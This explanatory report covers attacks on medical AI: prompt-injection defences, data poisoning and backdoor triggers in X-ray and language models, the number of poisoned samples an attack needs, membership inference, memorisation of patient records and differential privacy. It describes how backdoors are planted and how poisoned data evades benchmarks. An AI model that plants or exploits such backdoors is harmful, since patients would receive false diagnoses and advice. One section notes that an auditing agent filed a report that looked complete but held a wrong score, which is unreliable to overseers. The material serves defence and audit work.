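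The most direct defence against prompt injection is to separate data from instructions. One program could read a referral letter and pass on only set fields, such as age, medicines and allergies, to the model that gives advice. The program would leave out an instruction in the letter because it fits none of these fields, but it would still pass on a false allergy entry. The hospital would also lose any other information in the letter. Warnings in the prompt are easier to add but less dependable. When Clusmann and colleagues told the models to behave ethically, the success rate of injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64.8% to 27.8%, but the other three models did not improve. Adding a second model to supervise did not protect those three either.

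Developers should assume that the attacker knows the defence. If the hospital compresses every image, the tester should look for alterations that survive compression. If a second model checks the answers, the tester should try to mislead both models. It also helps to run the attack with alterations large enough to ruin the image, because if accuracy still does not fall, the test is faulty.

### AI agents as security auditors

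Many hospitals have nobody who can run such tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents* examined whether AI agents could run them. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and a written specification for four measurements: resistance to the one-step gradient attack, resistance to membership inference, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, and the number of steps needed to change a label. It had to write the code, combine the results into a score out of 100 and file a report.

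Three agents attempted six versions of the task three times each, for a total of 54 runs.

| Agent | Runs completed correctly | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

In five of its seven failures, GPT-4o stopped without submitting a report. Once it submitted an empty file, and once it combined correct measurements into a score of 34.84 when the right answer was 56.84. A hospital could easily miss this last kind of error because the report would look complete.

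The specification included an outline of every attack, so the study shows that agents can follow an audit plan but doesn't show that they can find new weaknesses. None of the audited models was a neural network. The scoring system comes from an earlier paper by the same author that has not had independent peer review.

The attack can also be too weak to justify the score. One model, trained on altered data, received full marks for resisting the gradient attack and 90.41 overall, above the threshold of 80 for clinical use. The agents had calculated that attack using a simpler surrogate, and the paper acknowledges that this may not have revealed any harmful direction. If the model had received only half of the 35 points for gradient resistance, its total would have been about 73, below the threshold.

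### Why unlearning does not help

Unlearning can fix a fault only if leaving certain records out of training would have prevented it, and for an adversarial example there are usually no such records. The attack on the linear classifier worked because thousands of small weights added up, and a model learns such weights from the data as a whole. When the same altered image misleads several models trained on different data, a single contributor's records are unlikely to be the cause. Prompt injection relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which the developer wants to keep.

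A backdoor trigger is also a change to the input, so the developer still has to work out which kind of attack occurred. Suppose the X-ray model in the worked case misses disease on an image with an unexplained mark. The developer can test the same image on a model trained on the 190,000 images from the other 19 hospitals. If that model also misses the disease, the excluded hospital's records probably did not cause the error. If it finds the disease, and the mark makes the original model miss disease in other patients as well, poisoned records are a more likely explanation. The developer should keep the altered images from these tests and repeat the tests after removing any records, because unlearning can make a model easier to mislead.

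## Finding out how little poisoned data it takes

The developer in the worked case needs to know whether 300 poisoned images among 200,000 could have caused the missed diagnoses, and whether the 60 that a search overlooks could cause more. Researchers have measured how much poisoned data an attack needs, but mostly on language models and everyday photographs. The amount depends partly on what the attacker wants the model to do.

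### Kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse in general, for example by putting random labels on many of its training images. It is the easiest kind to notice because accuracy falls on an ordinary test set. Targeted poisoning causes errors about chosen patients or topics, such as false statements about one vaccine. A backdoor limits the errors to inputs that contain the trigger. An attack can be both targeted and a backdoor, as in the archive scenario that Abtahi and colleagues describe, where the trigger is membership of a demographic group.

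Attackers can also choose whether to falsify labels. In the worked case, images that show disease are labeled "no finding", so a radiologist who checked them would see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned data must pass a manual check of their labels, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). For X-rays, an attacker could put the mark only on images of healthy lungs. Every label would be correct, but the model might still learn to associate the mark with "no finding".

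### How training ties a trigger to an answer

A small invented model shows how a backdoor forms. It gives each X-ray a score

s = b + v · t

Here b is the part of the score that comes from the lungs, t is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it is not, and v is the weight that the model gives to the mark. The probability of disease is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With the usual loss for such a model, the gradient for v is

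(p − y) · t

where y is 1 if the label says disease and 0 if it says "no finding".

On a clean image t is 0, so the gradient is 0 and v does not change. On a poisoned image t is 1 and y is 0, so each exposure lowers v by a small constant times p. Suppose the constant is 0.02, v starts at 0 and diseased lungs give b = 2, which is a probability of 88%. The model then gives a marked image of diseased lungs a probability of about 62% after 100 exposures to poisoned images and about 25% after 300. These figures are the same whether the training set also contains 10,000 clean images or a million. Accuracy on unmarked images also stays the same, because v has no effect when t is 0.

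The same formula explains why clean-label attacks usually need more data. If healthy lungs give a score of −3, the model already puts the probability of disease at about 5%, which is close to the correct label. Each exposure to a correctly labelled image therefore changes v by about a nineteenth as much as a mislabelled image would at the start of training.

Real networks differ from this model in ways that can make clean data matter. They have no separate weight for the mark, so training on other images can disturb what they have learned about it. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which erodes v whenever no poisoned image appears. Clean images with a similar mark would push v back up.

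### False medical claims in web text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested targeted poisoning without a trigger by simulating an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Most of the Pile's medical terms come from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, but many come from unreviewed web pages collected by crawlers. According to NYU Langone, where the research team works, an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's code shortly before a scheduled crawl.

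The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo write 5,000 false medical articles for each attacked topic and changed the training program to draw some of its text from them, so they did not need to publish anything. The articles averaged 600 tokens (words or parts of words), and 50,000 articles cost less than $100. According to TechSpot, the study covered 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications.

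The team trained one clean and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 31 billion tokens. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of all the text used to train the poisoned models. TechSpot mistakenly describes these figures as shares of the text on a topic. The poisoned models gave more harmful answers about both the attacked topics and medical topics that the false articles did not cover.

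The researchers then looked for the smallest amount of poisoned data that had an effect, using models with 4 billion parameters trained on about 105 billion tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

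TechSpot reports that over 7% of the poisoned model's answers were harmful at this level. The 4.8% is more plausibly a rise in percentage points, which would mean the clean model gave harmful answers a little over 2% of the time. A relative rise of 4.8% would be an increase from roughly 6.7% to 7%, too small for reviewers reading hundreds of passages to detect reliably. Carew gives the P value as 0.038, meaning that if poisoning had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance in about 4% of such comparisons. The evidence for an effect at 0.001% is therefore modest, and it comes from a single training collection.

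The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, which suggests that these tests are poor at detecting targeted poisoning. The benchmarks consist of multiple-choice, exam-style questions, whereas the reviewers read what the models wrote after openings such as the name of a vaccine followed by "risks". One of the benchmarks, MedMCQA, covers more than 2,000 health topics. If its questions were spread evenly across them, wrong answers on ten topics would lower a model's score by at most half a percentage point.

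Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies. They told a poisoned model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts and, in a separate test, fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful content, but the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a commercial chatbot might respond better. A program that checked answers against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

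The researchers also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for about 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the poisoned share has to stay the same as the training set grows.

### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption for backdoors. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

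A poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which shows how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)]

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. If every token is as unpredictable as a random choice among 50, the perplexity is 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

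The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack was similarly effective on both, even though the share differed by a factor of about 22.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

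The attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them appeared in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, so several samples in one step are less useful than the same samples spread over several steps. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the backdoor, even though adding more clean data around the poisoned samples made little difference.

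In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The result was similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service.

These experiments are strong evidence about simple backdoors, which made models produce gibberish or switch languages. Those changes are easy to notice, unlike a slightly wrong dose. Souly and colleagues do not know whether it takes more poisoned data to teach a model more complicated behaviour. They also do not know whether backdoors planted during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, survive the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. They did not test models larger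 than 13 billion parameters.

### When the share still matters

A short calculation helps to explain when the number of poisoned samples is decisive and when their share matters. Suppose that a model cannot tell certain training inputs apart, and that a fraction q of them have the attacker's label. If the model gives that label a probability p, its average loss on these inputs is

−q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

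This loss is lowest when p = q, so if 10% of the labels are false, the model minimizes it by giving the false answer a probability of 10%.

A rare trigger lets the model tell poisoned inputs from clean ones. Every input with the trigger has the attacker's label, so q is 1 however many clean inputs there are. The number of poisoned samples then determines whether the model takes enough steps to learn the association. Without a trigger, accurate examples compete with false ones about the same subject, and q falls as the number of accurate examples increases.

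By this reasoning, adding accurate text about vaccines should weaken the attack by Alber and colleagues more than adding the same amount of text about astronomy. Neither their experiment nor that of Souly and colleagues tested this. If the reasoning holds, both studies can be right, because an attacker may need more false articles as the accurate text on a topic grows, but still need roughly the same number of documents to plant a trigger.

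In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested attacks without a trigger on medical tasks. They fine-tuned language models on answers about real patients' notes. The poisoned answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary tests. The table compares models fine-tuned on clean answers with models fine-tuned on poisoned ones.

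| Model | Recommends vaccination: clean → poisoned | Recommends a dangerous drug combination: clean → poisoned | Recommends an ultrasound: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

Harmful advice became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data increased. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack requires a substantial number of poisoned examples, but the number and the share rose together, so the experiment does not show which mattered. The calculation predicts this gradual rise when clean and poisoned answers compete.

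Yang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o performed about equally well on medical benchmarks after clean and poisoned fine-tuning, which is true of most but not all of their comparisons. The model trained on poisoned vaccine advice scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, against 73.6% for the clean version, and the one trained on poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, against 67.7%. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error. A hospital would be unlikely to notice them because it would have no clean version for comparison. It could detect the attack more easily by asking the model about vaccines and drug combinations, since the harmful advice appears without a trigger.

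Some attacks are harder to trace to the poisoned data. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) studied general-purpose models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker publishes a dataset with altered reasoning, and a developer downloads it because it improves the model's performance. The model then reasons wrongly on a task that does not appear in the dataset. If a medical model were attacked this way, a developer who looked for poison only among examples of the failing task would not find it.

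An attacker can also change a model without poisoned data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer, describes PoisonGPT, an open model whose parameters attackers edited so that it spread misinformation. They then published it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such a model has no poisoned records to unlearn, so the developer would do better to replace it with a clean copy.

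### How much of the evidence is medical

Abtahi and colleagues state that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI, usually with an attack success rate of at least 60%. They give a range for each type of model, citing mostly studies from outside medicine.

| Type of model | Poisoned samples | What the main cited study tested |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 0.6–13 billion parameters | 250–500 | Fine-tuning on general language tasks |
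| Language model trained on human ratings | 100–250 | General harmful requests |
| Convolutional image network | 100–500 | Handwritten digits and traffic signs |
| Vision transformer | 200–400 | Older types of neural network |
| Language model trained by federated learning | 250 | Fine-tuning of a single model, without federation |
| Scheduling agent | 150–300 | Simulated environments |

Some of the citations do not match the claims. The study cited for vision transformers dates from 2018, two years before researchers introduced that design for classifying images. The model sizes in the first row match those in the 250-document study, but the row cites earlier work on fine-tuning. Abtahi and colleagues say that convolutional networks were tested on variants of two collections of everyday photographs and "some medical imaging datasets", but they do not say which results came from the medical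 images. The ten further references in their supplement may include better medical evidence.

Abtahi and colleagues also base their claim that an attack needs 200 to 400 poisoned images, whether the network trains on 10,000 images or a million, on the study of digits and traffic signs. That study used collections far smaller than a million images. They cite research on whether models can recognise race in medical images to support the idea that a patient's demographic group could act as a trigger. That research shows that a model could detect such a trigger, but the researchers did not poison any training data.

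The most direct evidence on medical images is limited too. In the pneumonia study on tiny X-rays, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, the smallest share of poisoned images was 1%, more than six times the share in the worked case. A hospital can reasonably plan for an attack with a few hundred images, but that number is an assumption taken from other fields.

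### Poisoned documents and hospitals

Neither the number nor the share of poisoned training records is a good guide to the risk in retrieval-augmented generation, because the model reads the documents when it answers. A common retrieval program converts each document and each question into a list of numbers and compares them with

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| · |d|)

Here q is the list for the question, d is the list for the document, and the vertical bars stand for their lengths. The program gives the model the most similar documents.

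Alber and colleagues gave their poisoned model accurate abstracts retrieved from a collection of about 23.5 million, but only nine different abstracts came up across all the test prompts. A false document that resembled a question more closely than any of those nine could have been retrieved instead, despite the millions of unrelated abstracts in the collection. However, the accurate abstracts did not significantly reduce harmful answers, so a retrieved false document may not affect a model's answer either. To investigate a wrong answer, a developer can check which documents the program retrieved, then ask the same question without them.

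In federated learning, the damage depends on what the malicious hospital controls. In a simple version with 20 equal hospitals, the server updates the shared model by averaging:

new model = old model + (1/20) · (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₂₀)

Each u is the change that one hospital proposes after training on its own patients' data. If someone poisons one hospital's records, averaging reduces the effect of that hospital's update to a twentieth in each round. But the other hospitals may not correct the backdoor, because their images do not contain the trigger, so its effect could build up over many rounds.

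An attacker who controls the hospital's training system can alter the update directly and make it larger to offset the averaging. The server can limit the size of each update, or take the median of the updates instead of the average. But Abtahi and colleagues warn that attackers can keep their updates within the range of honest ones. Strict limits may also suppress useful updates from a hospital whose patients differ from the rest. If the attacker changed the update rather than the patient records, the developer would have to remove the influence of that hospital's updates, because deleting the records would not undo the attack.

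### The dose in the worked case

The poisoned share in the worked case, 0.15%, is more than 900 times the share that succeeded against the 13-billion-parameter language model. The 300 poisoned images also fall within the range of 100 to 500 from Abtahi and colleagues. The developer can conclude that a share of 0.15% can be dangerous, but not that 300 images are always enough.

One reason is that a poisoned document gives the model many more predictions to learn than a poisoned image does. Each poisoned document in the 250-document study contained 400 to 900 random tokens, and the model learned to predict each of them, which made roughly 160,000 poisoned predictions in total. The 300 X-rays provide only 300 false labels in each pass through the data. However, learning to give one fixed answer when a mark is present may be easier than learning to write gibberish.

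With batches of 32, about 293 of the 6,250 batches in one pass would contain at least one poisoned image. Almost every poisoned image would therefore influence a separate gradient step, which favours an attacker if Souly and colleagues are right about the importance of steps. Abtahi and colleagues assume three to five passes through the data, which would give 900 to 1,500 exposures.

The number of passes also matters for the 60 poisoned images that remain after an incomplete search. Five passes would give 300 exposures, as many as one pass through the original 300. In the simple model with one weight for the mark, the backdoor would be equally strong in both cases. A real network might memorise the 60 images individually and fail to apply the rule to new patients. The failure of 100 poisoned documents to create a backdoor in the language experiments does not show that 60 poisoned images are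 safe.

The appearance of the mark could matter as much as the number of poisoned images. Suppose the mark resembles a letter that other hospitals routinely put on their X-rays, and 2,700 correctly labelled images of diseased lungs contain that letter. Only 300 of the 3,000 images of diseased lungs with either mark would then be labelled "no finding". If the model cannot tell the marks apart, it would give the false answer a probability of about 10%, and the backdoor would probably fail.

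The developer can measure these effects by training test models on data from the 19 unaffected hospitals, with known numbers of marked and mislabelled images added. These models should never be used on patients.

| Test model | Poisoned images | Total images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 190,000 | 0.158% |
| B | 300 | 95,000 | 0.316% |
| C | 150 | 95,000 | 0.158% |
| D | 60 | 190,000 | 0.032% |

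The developer should train each version several times, with the same number of passes through the data each time. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the training data, A and B should have similar attack success rates. If it depends on the share, A and C should have similar rates. D shows whether about 60 poisoned images can still create a working backdoor. If they can, the search for poisoned records has to find more than 240 of the 300.

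## Measuring what a model reveals about its patients

The developer in the worked case studies the backdoor by comparing models trained with and without poisoned images. The strongest membership inference attacks similarly compare models trained with and without a single patient's record. A developer can run such an attack before releasing a model to measure what the model would reveal about its patients, and again after unlearning as one check on whether it worked.

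### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest attack uses the loss. For a classifier, the loss on one record is

L = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that a record was a member of the training set if its loss is below some threshold.

This attack has a basic weakness, because some records, such as a clear X-ray of healthy lungs, are easy for any model and have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the attack on a classifier of everyday photographs, using 25,000 training images and 25,000 others. It was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.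 It was right for every image in the 1% with the highest loss. The attack could therefore show that an image was not in the training set, but not that it was.

Their own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, judges each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without. For each model, the attacker converts the probability p to

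φ = ln[p/(1 − p)]

This conversion spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1, so that the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then works out which group the target model's value fits better:

Λ = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀)

Here N is the height of a bell curve at φ. The mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ come from the models trained with the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ from those trained without it. A ratio far above 1 is evidence that the record was in the training data.

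Suppose that a model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on two invented X-rays, so φ is 2.94 for both, and that every standard deviation is 0.6.

| X-ray | Mean φ with the record | Mean φ without it | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 3.0 | 1.0 | About 190 |
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 3.0 | About 0.9 |

A loss threshold would give the same result for both images, but the likelihood ratio gives strong evidence that the unusual image was in the training set and almost no evidence about the ordinary one.

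To save computation, the attacker can train only models without the target record and check whether the target model is unusually confident about that record by comparison. Carlini and colleagues found that this version lost at most a fifth of the correct identifications at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Counting false accusations

The true positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

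Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, because average accuracy can hide serious harm. They imagine two attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Only the first reliably exposes anybody. On the photographs, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss threshold found almost none, although their average accuracies were much closer (63.8% and 59.4%).

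Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations when members are rare. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 were in the training set, and an attack with a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly identifies 10 of the 100 members and wrongly accuses about 10 of the 9,900 others. In general, the share of accusations that are correct is

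π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

where π is the share of candidates who are members, and TPR and FPR are the two rates. Here it is about 50%. If half of the candidates had been members, the same attack would have made 500 correct accusations and 5 false ones.

Many published tests assume that half of the candidates are members. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) repeated LiRA without this and other advantages. They first trained the photograph classifier with stronger measures against overfitting (fitting the training data too closely). The true positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and then to 0.5% when they also started from a network already trained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose with each change, from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%.

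The attacker also has to choose a threshold without knowing who the members are. When Jebreel and colleagues used reference models to set one, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate for the better-trained classifier averaged 0.033%. When 1% of candidates were members, on average about 67% of the records the attack labelled as members were correctly labelled, but this varied widely from model to model. None of their data were medical. As a quick check, any developer can divide the average loss on new records by the average loss on training records, as they suggest. The ratio was 71 for the original classifier, 1.9 after the measures against overfitting and 1.4 with the pre-trained network.

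Tests of Llemr, the language model that answers questions about health records, found only weak leakage. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, a loss-based attack identified 1.46% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Among the 10,000 candidates above, it would correctly identify one or two members and wrongly flag 99 other people. An attacker without the exact text would have to paraphrase the questions and answers, and doing so gave almost the same result. These results are averages over 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, so they could hide a few patients who are much more exposed.

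### Auditing one patient at a time

Earlier medical studies mostly reported averages too. *SoK* (2024), for example, suggested that current membership attacks may not pose severe risks to models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, which Knolle, Menten and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2026, instead measured the risk for each patient across seven datasets. This study is separate from the team's work on memorisation bias.

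| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 14 findings |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 14 findings |
| Fitzpatrick 17k, skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown | Benign, malignant or neither |
| FairVision, retinal images | 28,542 | 28,542 | Healthy or one of six eye conditions |
| EMBED, mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | Breast density |
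| PTB-XL, ECGs | 21,799 | 18,869 | Normal or four kinds of abnormality |
| MIMIC-IV-ED, emergency records | 418,007 | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given patient and about 100 had not. They gave each record a score,

A = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)]

where Φ is the normal distribution function and the other symbols have the same meaning as in LiRA. The score is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. A score of 0.5 means that the attacker learns nothing, and 1 means that the two groups of models are perfectly distinguishable. In the invented example, the unusual X-ray scores 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.59.

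Each patient's score was the highest among that patient's records, since identifying one record is enough to expose the patient. Taking the highest score slightly exaggerates the risk for people with many records. With 100 models in each group, a record that leaks nothing would typically score within about 0.04 of 0.5, and the highest score among 19 such records would be about 0.57, so chance cannot explain scores close to 1.

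The average results were close to random guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients. For some patients, the attack was almost always right. The researchers had taken standard precautions against overfitting, so careless training does not explain this exposure. They note that even the average true positive rate at very low false positive rates, the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommend, does not show how exposed these patients are.

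The risk rose steeply with model size. For the skin photographs, the researchers counted the patients with a score of at least 0.95.

| Model | Patients scoring 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128 × 128 pixel images | 1 in 10 |

The dataset does not identify patients, so the researchers treated every photograph as a different person. One in 10,000 is then only one or two photographs, while one in ten is more than 1,600. The last model also made much better diagnoses than the convolutional networks, so a developer who chose a small model would have to accept worse diagnoses. The last model was pre-trained on 14 million everyday images, which shows that the pre-training Jebreel and colleagues found protective on average does not protect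 everyone. The same trend appeared on the CheXpert X-rays, although the attacks were generally less successful there.

Exposed patients often belonged to groups with few records in the training data. Knolle and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 1% of records with the whole dataset. Among the emergency records, those from patients with Medicaid (the US public insurance for people on low incomes) were 126% more common in this top 1% than expected. Records from Black patients were 31% more common, and those from patients with cancer were 18% more common. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models predicted only breast density and never received the tumour findings.

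Group size explains only part of the risk, since the correlation between them was weak to moderate. A plausible mechanism is that a model can learn about a common type of image from thousands of patients, but about a rare type only from the few patients who have it. Each of those patients then has more effect on the model, as the unusual X-ray does in the invented example.

### What the attacker needs and learns

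According to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, the target patient's data, and other models trained on the same type of data. An ordinary user account can be enough access if the model returns probabilities. The patient's data could come from an earlier theft.

The third requirement is easier to meet than it used to be. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using a single public model as the reference, without training anything. Their average scores were 0.61 and 0.65. But in each test the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals' images rather than recognition of individual records.

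An attacker may not need a patient's full record. In the emergency dataset, some patients remained highly exposed when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For ECGs, one of the 12 leads was enough for some patients. Removing names does not prevent leakage either. In *De-identification is not enough*, an attack on a program that assigned diagnosis codes to de-identified hospital notes scored 0.79 on average. Using shorter notes reduced the leakage but also made the program less accurate.

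What the attacker learns depends on who was in the training set, as in the earlier example of the HIV clinic. In the worked case, a successful attack would show only that someone had a chest X-ray at one of 20 hospitals. TUM describes a more serious hypothetical in which an insurer learns that a former cancer patient's data was used to train a tumour model and charges that person a higher premium without explaining why.

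Even a very exposed patient keeps some deniability. For the unusual X-ray in the invented example, LiRA would have a true positive rate of about 60% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the attacker started with a 1% estimate of the chance that the X-ray was in the training data, about one accusation in seven would be wrong. An attacker who already knows that the person was treated at the right hospital starts from a much higher probability and can be far more confident.

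### Text that language models repeat

Language models can also reproduce parts of their training data. To find memorised text, an attacker can generate many passages and check which ones are much more probable under the target model than under another model. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* notes that rare and unique passages are the most vulnerable, and clinical records contain many of them.

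*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured what a model reveals about real patients. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to help with diagnosis. After fine-tuning, the model's first diagnosis was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%. The researchers then prompted the model with part of each training record and compared its output with the original.

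The 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information that also appeared in the patients' notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. A correct age could be a guess, so the names are better evidence of memorisation, though some may have been doctors' names. The researchers had left identifying details in the records to see what the model would repeat. Hospitals usually remove such details first, but a manual check of 200 outputs found 30 that the detection program had missed. The check also found 98 other sensitive items, such as a history of substance use or details about relatives.

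The fine-tuned model copied text more often when the attacker already had more of the record. With 50 tokens of a record as the prompt, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens in 2.3% of cases, and the original Llama 3 never did. With 500 tokens, the rates were 28.2% for the fine-tuned model and 7.2% for the original. The original model had not trained on these records, so some of the matches probably came from standard phrases or from text repeated within a record.

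Stopping training early does not fully solve the problem, because in a related medical model, copying had already increased by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Further training on clean data does not reliably erase memorised text either. After another model was trained on new medical questions, 50% to 87% of the memorised passages were common to the versions before and after, depending on the source text and the length of the prompt.

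### Recovering images from federated updates

Federated learning keeps patient records in each hospital, but it doesn't prevent membership inference, because the attack works on the finished model. It also gives the server's operator another source of information, the updates that the hospitals send.

A linear classifier shows how an update can contain an image. Its score is s = w · x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w the weights and b a constant. For one image with label y and predicted probability p, the gradients are

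for w: (p − y) · x  and  for b: p − y

Dividing the first by the second gives x, the patient's image. With a batch of 32 images, the division gives only a mixture of them. The images are even harder to separate if the hospital takes many training steps before sending an update.

Deep networks rarely allow such a simple calculation, so an attacker usually has to search for an image that would produce the observed update. Knolle and colleagues cite a 2020 study that did this and a 2022 study in which the attacker modified the shared network so that its updates exposed the data directly. They left these attacks out of their audit because they thought the required access was unrealistic in a careful deployment. That assumption is reasonable for a finished product, but the server in a federated project receives the updates by design. Both studies used everyday photographs, so they do not show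 how often someone could recover a usable X-ray from a hospital's update.

Hospitals can send larger combined updates, or encrypt them so that the server can read only their sum. But encryption makes poisoned data harder to find, because the server can no longer inspect any single hospital's update.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Training is random, so each set could produce many different models. For every set S of possible models, the guarantee is

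P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M(D) is the model trained on D, ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions, which is 0 in a pure guarantee. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

The guarantee also limits membership inference, because an attack's true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. With a pure guarantee (δ = 0) at ε = 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members. Among the 10,000 candidates, it would on average find fewer than one of the 100 members and wrongly label about 10 other people as members.

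To provide this protection, the training program makes two changes to each step. It shortens the gradient of any record that exceeds a set length C, and it adds random noise to the total:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/|gᵢ|) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for record i, |gᵢ| is its length and B is the number of records in the batch. The method adds the noise to the model's updates, although TUM describes it as making small modifications to the training data.

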